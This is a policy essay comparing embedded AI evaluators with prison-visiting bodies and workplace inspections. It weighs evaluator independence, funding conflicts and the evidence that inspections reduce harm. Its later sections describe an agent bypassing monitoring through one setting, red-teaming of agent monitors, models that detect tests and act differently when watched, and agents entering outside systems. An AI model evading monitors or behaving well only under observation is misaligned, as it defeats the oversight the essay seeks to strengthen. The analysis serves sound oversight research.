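The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed group got all three together. Repeat measurements might have been enough without the central pool, or auditors might have ignored them while they still depended on the plants for business. A government that copied only the central pool would be guessing that it works on its own. The accuracy bonus was added a year later for the whole group at once, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in the second year.

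### Who picks and pays the AI evaluators

AI companies choose their evaluators, as the Gujarati plants did. An important difference is that the companies mostly don't pay evaluators a fee, but evaluators still receive money and favours in other ways.

METR is funded mainly by donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses.

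The ban on employees' donations is stricter than METR's earlier policy. METR's founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

Transluce, OpenAI's assessor, still accepts donations from employees of AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce therefore received over five times as much from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own. It deserves credit for publishing the figures, but the policy counts only people employed at an AI company when they gave, so a donation from someone who had resigned the week before would not appear.

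Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, including one from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Goodfire is a company whose investors include Anthropic, which joined its April 2025 funding round. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum goes further, saying evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the companies, accept rewards that depend on their findings, or have to fear losing their funding after an unflattering report.

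Accenture, which Anthropic has chosen as an evaluator, meets one of the two standards but not the other. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to large corporations, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on them. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. But it has other business with Anthropic, and its consultants would find it awkward to sell a model that their colleagues had just called unsafe.

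Anthropic and OpenAI picked these evaluators without anything like the selection process that OHCHR recommends for NPMs, which includes public advertisements and consultation of civil society.

### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they would worry a prison inspectorate. An inspector who shared an office building with prison governors and socialised with them would probably find it harder to report that one of them had covered up an assault.

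METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a good test. Staff should write out the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in criticizing the whole field of AI evaluation. He traces how the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. His argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, and he doesn't claim that any particular evaluator has slanted a report.

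A second essay is more specific. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, the Forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist asks whether anyone on an evaluation *simultaneously* works for the company or a direct competitor. This misses several obvious problems:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this but could still answer "No" to the checklist question.
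- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job.
- AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but could carry on working at OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

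Other fields have long had conflict-of-interest rules that cover such gaps. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing company discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Evaluators can also form new ties after they arrive. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a badge and a desk will enjoy the Friday drinks and come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Nuclear regulators face the same risk and limit how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, traditionally to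 seven years. An AI company can change almost beyond recognition in two years, so evaluators would need to rotate sooner.

### Gyges against METR

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks these problems disqualify METR altogether. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to a September proposal in which Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. It makes four main objections.

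Gyges thinks the most serious problem for METR's independence is social. Accounting rules would normally require an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same under those rules. The second problem is the difference in size, since METR has told the press it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.

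The third factor is money. Gyges points out that free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, are worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Anthropic investors. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the research institute RAND that more recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

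The fourth is that Anthropic can simply make METR leave.

METR's published work is the best reply to the first objection, because people who mainly wanted to protect their friends would probably have written gentler reports. METR wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, and Jurkovic and colleagues criticised Anthropic's monitoring in a review that the company could have vetoed. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that, under the newer terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

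This reply shows that METR is willing to criticise, but not what a less friendly evaluator would have found. In Gujarat, the audit reports looked plausible on paper, and the researchers discovered they were false only by measuring the same emissions again.

The objection about size is weaker than it looks, because inspectors are always outnumbered and manage by sampling. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website and has the money to hire more. The team of six at Anthropic still can't follow most of what the company does, so METR shouldn't imply otherwise.

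Gyges is right about the tokens. If Anthropic withdrew them, METR would have to buy access with its donors' money or do less research. The $10 million traced through RAND matters less. Even if it is part of the $71 million METR raised this year, it is about 14% of the total, and losing it would hurt METR but not close it. As Bak-Coleman argues, having more donors helps less if most of them belong to the same social circle.

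The last objection is correct, and METR has been fairly candid about its lack of authority. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors, which doesn't hold while METR has no legal powers. Gyges calls the comparison a deliberate attempt to sabotage real regulation, but Amodei's later call for a federal law on embedded evaluators counts against that.

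### Would a government body be more independent?

A public inspectorate with a legal right of entry wouldn't need an AI company's goodwill, its tokens or donations from its investors. It would clearly be more independent of the company than METR is, though governments have interests of their own.

Governments are large customers of AI companies. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government may also want its own companies to stay ahead of China's, and may not welcome a report recommending that one of them stop using its best model for a month. It could also use an inspection to punish a company that had fallen out with the president.

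The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, belongs to a ministry that also wants the AI sector to grow. Both are in much the same position as a prison inspectorate inside a justice ministry. The American centre has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its assessments, an example of what can happen to a body in that position.

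OPCAT faces a harder version of this conflict, because the state that sets up an NPM also runs most of the prisons. It requires the state to give the visitors functional independence, and later guidance added fixed terms, a separate budget and control over their own programme. An AI inspectorate could get its budget directly from the legislature and have the right to publish its findings even if the White House objected. If the administration could silence it, the inspectorate would be of little use to the public, even if it were independent of the companies.

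Such a body could delegate evaluations through an equivalent of Gujarat's central pool, funded by a levy on companies. It would exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, choose among the rest by lot and pay them a fixed fee that also covered the tokens they used. A second evaluator would then repeat a random sample of the first one's work.

The repeat checks wouldn't have to be extensive. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 factual findings and has shaded five of them in the company's favour. If someone else rechecks ten of the 50 at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the five is

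1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%.

Those odds would worry an evaluator who cared about its reputation. The method works best for findings that somebody can reproduce, such as whether a monitor caught 50 test agents, and less well for broad judgements. Two honest evaluators could read the evidence about Anthropic's research speed and disagree, whereas a chimney's emissions either exceed the limit or don't. Cotra's proposal to publish more of the underlying evidence would help here.

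### Experts who have never worked for a laboratory

Choosing visitors by lottery requires a large enough pool of qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, or it can't audit that role's work. Most people who have trained a frontier model learned how at one of a handful of companies, and those companies pay extremely well. METR's founder has written that METR competes directly with them for staff.

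The evaluators also recruit from each other. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list. If a few dozen people move between the same organisations, appointing a second evaluator adds less independence than it seems to.

Prison visiting bodies also have trouble finding members who are both knowledgeable and independent, though the problem is milder than in AI oversight. Tunisia advertised for members of its new national preventive mechanism (NPM) in November 2013, got too few applicants, and repeated the call several times before parliament elected 16 members in March 2016. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) considers serving prison professionals unsuitable as members because of their conflicts of interest, but it lets NPMs bring in outside experts where they lack knowledge.

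The same division would suit AI evaluation. A former OpenAI engineer could show a team how the training system works and where the logs are, while people without ties to OpenAI drew the conclusions. Some roles don't need experience at an AI lab. A security specialist from a bank can check who has permission to change the monitoring code, and a statistician can choose the sample of logs.

A ban based on the 48-month rule from *PNAS* would be too strict, because it would exclude almost everyone who has left an AI lab since ChatGPT came out. The rule would work well for disclosure, combined with a shorter ban, perhaps two years, on former employees signing findings about their old company.

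Job offers need a firmer rule, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it. Anyone who starts talking to the company about a job should leave the evaluation that day. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave government. If AI companies want to compare their evaluators to bank supervisors, they could promise to observe the same one-year wait before hiring them. Some researchers would then be less willing to become evaluators, so the evaluators' funders would probably have to raise salaries.

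## Do preventive visits reduce harm?

Good visitors are hard to find and expensive to keep independent, so it matters whether their visits reduce harm. When states negotiated OPCAT, the case for visits relied mostly on the experience of people who had made them. Since then, researchers have found modest evidence that independent monitoring reduces torture, and better evidence that inspections reduce workplace injuries. They have also had to explain why repeated inspections of one English hospital missed the abuse there.

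### Sixteen countries over thirty years

In 2011 the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned a study of whether the measures it promotes work. Two academics, Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, led a team of more than 20 researchers and published the results in 2016 as a book, *Does Torture Prevention Work?* Carver explains the study's design in a summary with the same title.

The team studied 16 countries, from Norway to Ethiopia, in every year from 1985 to 2014. Sixteen countries are too few for statistics, but counting each year in each country separately gives 480 "country-years". For each country-year, the researchers assessed 66 preventive measures, such as whether police told a suspect's family about the arrest. A measure scored 2 if it met international standards, 1 if it partly did and 0 if it was missing or worthless. For example, medical examinations of detainees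 scored 0 if police officers routinely sat in on them.

Measuring torture itself was harder. Torturers work in secret, and states tend to start recording cases only when they have decided to stop them, so an open country can look worse than a repressive one. One existing index even implied that torture was more common in the UK than in Ethiopia. Carver and Handley therefore built their own score from human rights reports, other documents and interviews. It runs from 0 to 5:

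- up to three points for frequency, from absent to routine;
- one more point if torture happened throughout the country;
- one more if it was especially severe.

Petersen (2018), in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, points out that this produces some odd ties. A country with a few severe cases spread across its whole territory scores 3 (1 + 1 + 1), as does a country where police in one region routinely use less severe torture (3 + 0 + 0). Carver and Handley replied that they needed to record severity because preventive measures sometimes led police to use milder methods. In Turkey, this happened before torture became less frequent.

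### Safeguards came first and visits third

The researchers sorted the 66 measures into four groups and ranked them by how strongly they went with less torture.

| Group | Examples | Link with less torture |
|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Holding people only in official places, telling their families, prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor | Strongest |
| Prosecution of torturers | Independent investigations, convictions, no amnesties | Second |
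| Monitoring | Regular visits, private interviews, published reports | Third |
| Complaints bodies | Ombudsmen who handle individual complaints | None detectable |

The actual practices of police and prison staff mattered much more than the legal requirements. In *Detention safeguards*, Carver gives the example of a 1984 British law that provided a free lawyer in every police station and required police to record interviews with suspects. He considers this law the decisive step in almost eliminating torture from the British criminal justice system.

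Among the monitoring practices, not punishing monitors for their work was most closely linked to less torture, followed by interviewing detainees. Among the legal powers, the power to visit unannounced had the strongest link.

The statistical case for visits is weaker than the ranking suggests. Higher scores in each group, taken alone, were associated with less torture. But once the researchers controlled for democracy, conflict, economic development and population, only detention practice remained significant, and Petersen says it did so only "nearly consistently". APT's claim that monitoring bodies "have a clear effect on reducing torture" is stronger than these results justify.

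### Who gets the credit for a lawyer?

Carver and Handley observed that governments trying to end torture brought in lawyers, prosecutions and visits at about the same time. This makes it hard to tell which measure helped, or whether a government's determination would have been enough without some of them.

Petersen, a doctor and former vice-chair of the SPT, thinks the ranking may also understate the effect of visits. Visitors might persuade a police force to let every suspect call a lawyer, and the lawyers' presence might stop the beatings. A regression that compares police forces with equal access to lawyers would show no benefit from the visits, even though they started the change. He notes that monitoring scores rose more than any others during the 30 years, as torture declined, and that the book didn't analyse what happened to monitors' recommendations.

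Carver and Handley replied that their regressions did examine how the measures interacted. They accept that visitors can lead to safeguards, but say the safeguards still have the primary effect and that a government can introduce them without visitors, as Britain did. Both sides could be right. The study probably underestimates the effect of visitors whose recommendations the authorities adopt, but nobody can say by how much.

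It also wasn't a test of OPCAT. According to APT, only two of the countries had a working NPM during any part of the period. The torture score leaves out neglect and poor conditions, which take up much of visitors' time.

APT had an interest in a finding that visits reduce harm. Carver says he and Handley took the work only after APT guaranteed that it would not interfere with the methods or the results. The ranking suggests that APT kept its word, since it has campaigned for visits since the 1970s and is unlikely to have chosen to rank them third. APT was less careful in its publicity, later writing that torture decreased in all 16 countries, although Petersen reports that the researchers found no torture in Norway to begin with.

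### Full marks in Georgia

In 2019, at the request of Georgia's NPM, Carver and Handley returned to the country to assess the NPM's first ten years. Carver and Handley, in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, describe a model with four parts:

- what the visitors have, such as money, legal powers and independence;
- what they do, such as unannounced visits and private interviews;
- whether the authorities adopt their recommendations;
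- whether torture declines.

Part of the model is a questionnaire of 63 items, each weighted by how closely the measure it covers correlated with less torture in the 2016 book. Because the weights come from that book, a country's high score can't independently confirm the book's findings.

Georgia's NPM got full marks for its monitoring practice. Between 2008 and 2018, the country's overall monitoring score rose from 83% to 97%, and its detention safeguards score rose from 55% to 60%. Torture fell from a high of 5 to 2 on the researchers' scale. The researchers reasoned that better monitoring or better detention practice was the most likely cause, because the scores for prosecution and complaints hadn't changed.

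This reasoning leaves out much of the Georgian politics that the paper itself describes. Torture by police had dropped sharply before the NPM existed. The NPM then reported torture in prisons year after year, and the government ignored it. In 2012 a leaked video of the torture caused a national scandal, voters elected a new government, and the authorities adopted many of the NPM's old recommendations. They also halved the prison population, which made most other improvements easier.

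Some smaller changes are easier to trace to preventive visits. Police stations used to keep camera footage for 24 hours and now keep it for about a month, so a detainee who reports a beating a week later can point to a recording. Carver and Handley attribute this change directly to the NPM's recommendations.

A newer project, Heintze's *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates* (2025), compares NPMs statistically across many more countries. Heintze collected 718 of their annual reports and used language models to extract details such as how many visits they made and whether anyone obstructed them. Her draft sets out hypotheses and methods but has no results yet. Its main question is why some governments create strong NPMs and others weak ones, so even the finished paper may not show whether visits reduce torture.

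Her theory still helps interpret other studies. She expects governments with good human rights records to create strong NPMs because they have little to fear from the reports. Governments with worse records may create them to gain something, such as EU membership, and may later restrict them if the reports are too embarrassing. If she is right, countries with strong NPMs would have less torture even if the visits achieved nothing. Comparing AI companies that invite evaluators with those that don't would have the same flaw.

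### Seven inspections of Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a private hospital in County Durham for adults with learning disabilities or autism. It was registered to treat people detained under the Mental Health Act, according to Durham Safeguarding Adults Partnership's *Safeguarding Adults Review on Whorlton Hall* (2022). BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse* reports that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspected the hospital seven times between 2015 and 2019.

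In 2019 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of staff taunting, intimidating and restraining patients at Whorlton Hall. The hospital closed, and prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine staff. In April 2023 a court found four support workers guilty of ill-treatment, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes* (2023).

The CQC had missed an early chance to look harder. In 2015 one of its inspectors, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, concluded in a draft report that the hospital "required improvement". He had found too few staff, a lack of training and a failure to follow patients' care plans, which were reasonable grounds to look for abuse. The CQC didn't publish the report, partly because managers thought that some of the findings lacked evidence. The next year it rated the hospital "good", according to BBC News. David Noble, who reviewed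 the episode for the CQC, concluded that the decision not to publish was wrong.

The CQC also asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, why its inspections had failed. She heard about a "toxic culture" among a small group of long-serving staff, known as the "alpha group", and found that some staff had deliberately misled inspectors. The inspectors had relied too little on people outside that group. According to Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy*, her review suggested that three things might have revealed the abuse:

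- in-depth interviews with patients and their families;
- camera footage;
- interviews with short-term staff who had since left.

Former short-term staff are especially good sources because they have seen the wards from the inside but no longer have to work with the people they might accuse. HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker* reports that Murphy also thought more unannounced visits could have exposed the failings sooner.

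Her second report, in December 2020, recommended that the CQC stop rating a service "good" if it frequently restrained or secluded patients, or if it couldn't show how it supported whistleblowers (Challenging Behaviour Foundation, *CQC publish phase 2 of review into regulation of Whorlton Hall*, 2020). The first change would make inspectors count frequent restraint against a service even when staff had completed the paperwork correctly.

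After Whorlton Hall, the CQC made "closed cultures" a central part of its work. It uses the term for services where a poor culture puts people at risk of harm, often with little open communication among staff or with patients and their families. CQC's *COVID-19 Insight 12* explains that these cultures can develop deliberately or unintentionally, as risks accumulate. They can also develop outside closed institutions, for example in an office team that hides its mistakes, and some locked wards may have staff who readily admit theirs.

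An AI company could have a closed culture in one research group while its other staff talk freely. Evaluators who met only the people responsible for a project, as OpenAI's current offer might allow, could miss that culture the way the CQC did. Murphy's findings suggest they should also talk to contractors and people who have left the team.

Whorlton Hall shows that a professional inspectorate with legal powers can visit seven times and still miss abuse that staff are determined to hide. The case is well known because inspections failed there, so we can't infer from it how often inspections fail.

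### A lottery for factory inspections

The strongest evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from workplace safety. Inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt, and injuries would probably fall afterwards anyway, since an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. This makes simple comparisons misleading. But from 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that hadn't been inspected.

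Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that there was no sign of harm to jobs, wages or sales. The sales estimate was imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The California researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in companies' own logs, because inspection can make a log longer even as the workplace gets safer. Inspectors often find that a company has kept poor records and tell it to improve them. After federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for bad record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. An AI company that lets evaluators in may similarly report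 more incidents in the first year, and that would not prove that the evaluators made things worse.

The study wasn't quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the full list the agency had used for its lottery, so they had to find matching workplaces for comparison. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

The same team later studied a federal programme that selected workplaces for inspection by a true lottery, with 13,251 workplaces in the study. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

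*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) finds a larger reduction for the same programme, 9% over five years. Part of the difference may arise because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery received an inspection within three years anyway, which would make a simple comparison understate the effect.

An inspection cost the agency about $3,400. That is $4,250 per serious injury prevented at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries per inspection, and about $1,400 at the higher estimate of 2.4. Both seem cheap, although employers also had to pay for the repairs.

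Other studies mostly point the same way. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 of them and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3% to 43%. The individual results varied greatly and most of the studies were observational, so the lottery results are probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

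### Deterrence, detection and learning

These studies offer some support for three ways visits might make an AI company safer. Staff might behave better because someone may check on them, visitors might find problems, and the company might learn from what the visitors find and make lasting changes.

The best evidence is for deterrence, but it comes from studies of inspectors who could impose fines. Schubert and colleagues report that high penalties made enforcement more effective but low ones didn't, and that inspections worked better when they led to formal orders. In the Gujarat experiment, too, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close a plant. Embedded evaluators can only write reports, not impose fines or issue orders, so it would be optimistic to expect a 9% improvement from them.

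Levine also cautioned that the California study measured the effect of actual inspections, not whether the threat of inspection changed workplaces that inspectors never visited. Advocates of preventive visits hope this kind of threat will protect prisoners between visits.

Improvements may not spread even within one company. Schubert and colleagues describe a study in which inspecting one of a company's sites didn't necessarily make its other sites safer. In another study they describe, companies caught breaking the rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. METR's planned assessment of one large OpenAI training run could similarly make that run safer without stopping engineers from taking the same shortcuts on the next one.

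The evidence that visitors detect problems consists mainly of individual cases, which don't show how much visitors usually miss. Georgia's visitors identified torture that the government wouldn't acknowledge. German visitors criticised random strip searches at Straubing prison, and Heintze recounts that a prisoner there later used their report to help win €12,000 at the European Court of Human Rights. In the most relevant case, METR discovered in March that changing one setting let an agent bypass Anthropic's monitoring. Whorlton Hall is the main case in which visitors missed abuse.

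An AI company could measure its evaluators' detection rate directly by having a separate team hide 20 known faults in a test system, such as an unmonitored agent or an excessive permission, and counting how many the evaluators find. If they found 12, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. A prison could not ethically run an equivalent test, because officers would have to mistreat prisoners. The company would still learn little about how well its evaluators find faults that nobody had thought of planting.

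There is reasonable evidence that institutions learn from visits. An improvement that lasts five years seems more likely to come from fixing a problem than from staff being careful for a week, though managers might also have feared another visit. The camera rule in Georgia is a clearer case because it still protects people when no visitor is there.

Carver and Handley also rank protections that work every day highly. The safeguard they found most important was that police hold people only in official, recorded places. In Kyrgyzstan, police got around both the safeguards and the monitors by delaying suspects' arrival at such places. The closest equivalent at an AI company is a rule that no agent may run outside the company's inventory and logs. This is an analogy, not a finding about AI, but it suggests that evaluators could do more good by getting such a rule adopted and testing it than by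 reading another thousand transcripts.

### The catastrophe that didn't happen

None of these studies measured whether inspections prevent rare, very large harms, such as an AI catastrophe, which might happen once or never. Injuries are common enough to count, and workplaces in the federal lottery had about 20 serious ones each over four years. Even so, with more than 13,000 workplaces, the result fell just short of statistical significance. Torture was common enough in most of the countries Carver and Handley studied for them to track it from year to year.

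Suppose, purely for illustration, that each frontier company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that inspections halve it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

company-years with inspections, and as many without. With six companies, three of them inspected, the trial would last more than 1,500 years.

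Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that inspections work. If inspections cut each company's annual risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that six companies would get through a decade without one would rise from about 55% (0.99⁶⁰) to 74% (0.995⁶⁰). People would probably credit the inspectors whether or not the inspections had helped.

Researchers could instead count near misses, such as agents that access external systems without permission or alerts that nobody opens for a week. A company with hundreds of training and evaluation runs a year could let evaluators choose by lottery which runs to examine closely, and then compare how the teams they visited and the other teams behaved afterward. As in the California example, the researchers should count near misses from records that the teams don't keep themselves, such as network traffic.

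Fewer near misses would be good news, but they wouldn't prove that a catastrophe had become less likely. Most of the injuries inspectors prevent may be cuts and falls, and a factory can have fewer of those without being any less likely to explode. Similarly, evaluators might stop many small escapes from test environments and still miss a model that behaves well until it has the access it needs to cause serious harm.

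## Where does the comparison break down?

Prisons have no close equivalent to a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious harm. Several other differences between prisons and AI companies also weaken parts of the visiting method. Most of these problems can be at least partly fixed, and bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already use some of the fixes.

### The people at risk are mostly outside

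Prison visitors protect the people inside an institution from those who run it, whereas an evaluator at an AI company mainly protects people outside the company. In 2026 the victims included Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare agency. GovAI also lists three organisations whose production systems Anthropic's models entered during cybersecurity tests, and another company that a Meta model compromised.

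Private interviews are less useful at an AI company, because the victims aren't on the premises and may not know that anything has happened. A prisoner knows that an officer hit him, but Services Australia learned of the June break-in from OpenAI's email 84 days later. Evaluators can interview the company's staff, but staff resemble prison officers more than prisoners. They know a great deal, but most haven't suffered from what went wrong, and some would look bad if it came out.

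Evaluators could partly fix this by using the agents' network logs to find possible victims. Each month they could pick 50 outside systems at random from the logs and ask the owners whether they had expected the contact. Most answers would reveal nothing unusual, but an owner who hadn't noticed anything could search its own records, which the AI company can't edit.

The difference also weakens follow-up. Prisoners have lawyers, families and campaign groups who press ministers to act on a bad report. The future victims of an AI accident don't yet know they will be harmed, so nobody lobbies for them in particular. Companies have some interest of their own in preventing accidents. GovAI quotes OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That interest is weakest where the damage falls entirely on someone else, which is where a public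 authority would be most useful.

### Models that notice a test

An inspector can see that a cell is damp, but nobody can see from a model's weights whether it would disable a monitor. Evaluators have to infer this largely from the model's behaviour, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Apollo Research (2026) noted in May that several frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and two versions of Anthropic's Opus, had speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. The evaluators knew this because the models wrote it in their reasoning. Apollo expects more capable models to conceal such suspicions better.

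In an August experiment, Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

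The companies' incentives add to the problem. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the people who measure AI models work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build them. As companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, a model "performs for the test" and may behave differently in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks and evaluators give it 500 test tasks. If it can't tell that these are tests, they should see about ten cases. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, they should expect only one, and the chance that they see none is

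0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A model like this has in effect received notice of most of its inspections, even if the company hasn't.

The best fix is probably to read records of the model's real work. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that they are looking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real interactions don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. Logs show what a model does with its current permissions, but evaluators need tests to find out what it might do with more. They could also give a model the same task twice, once in an obvious test and once in a close copy of real work. A large gap between the results would be a reason to distrust the other tests.

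Another remedy is to keep models' reasoning readable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from an AI think tank, recommends minimum standards for readability, along with more time and access for outside evaluators. It warns that competition may push companies towards designs that no longer reason in human language, so this remedy could stop working. It already works less well if a model can omit from its reasoning that it suspects a test.

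A model's statements about its own conduct are weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose that one model in ten has been evading a monitor, and evaluators ask every model whether it has done so. Evaders deny it 90% of the time, and innocent models deny it 99% of the time, with the other 1% confessing out of confusion. A denial then lowers the probability that a model is an evader only from 10% to about 9%, while a confession raises it to about 53%. Evaluators should therefore follow up confessions and give denials almost no weight.

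Interviewing more copies of a model doesn't help much. If three prisoners on different wings separately give the same account of an officer, an inspector has good reason to believe them. A thousand copies of one model have all had the same training, so they may all give the same false account.

### A system without walls

OPCAT gives inspectors access to places of detention, whereas the boundaries of an AI system in internal use are hard to define, because it can call on other models, change the code those models rely on and start training runs. Kwon and Casper argue that no single method, whether checking inputs, checking outputs or auditing periodically, captures the combined risk.

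This makes it harder to report on a system the way inspectors report on a wing. Evaluators could instead inspect the connections between systems. They would start with one agent and list everything it can read, change or start. They would then do the same for whatever it can reach, because an agent with no access to the monitoring code may still be able to instruct another agent that has it. They could never map a whole company this way, but they could maintain a map of the systems that control training and monitoring.

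### Private premises

When a state ratifies OPCAT, it opens institutions that it runs or allows to operate to inspectors. AI companies' offices are private, and the companies have no comparable duty to admit anyone. Basu summed up the White House Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Congress could create such a duty, but inspectors would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The agency had picked the business through its selection process, without having received a complaint. The owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one.

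The ruling still allows preventive visits. The Court said that inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they show that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. An AI inspectorate that chose companies and teams by a published lottery would probably meet this standard. Inspectors can also apply for the warrant without telling the owner, which preserves some surprise.

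Inspectors can enter businesses in some "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also provide a substitute for a warrant, by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

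AI companies probably don't qualify as closely regulated at present. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), and it declined to add hotels. California's main law on frontier AI is little more than a year old. But a legislature would have one good counterargument from *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 mining case. In that case, the Court said a long history of regulation couldn't be the only test, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power would then not qualify.

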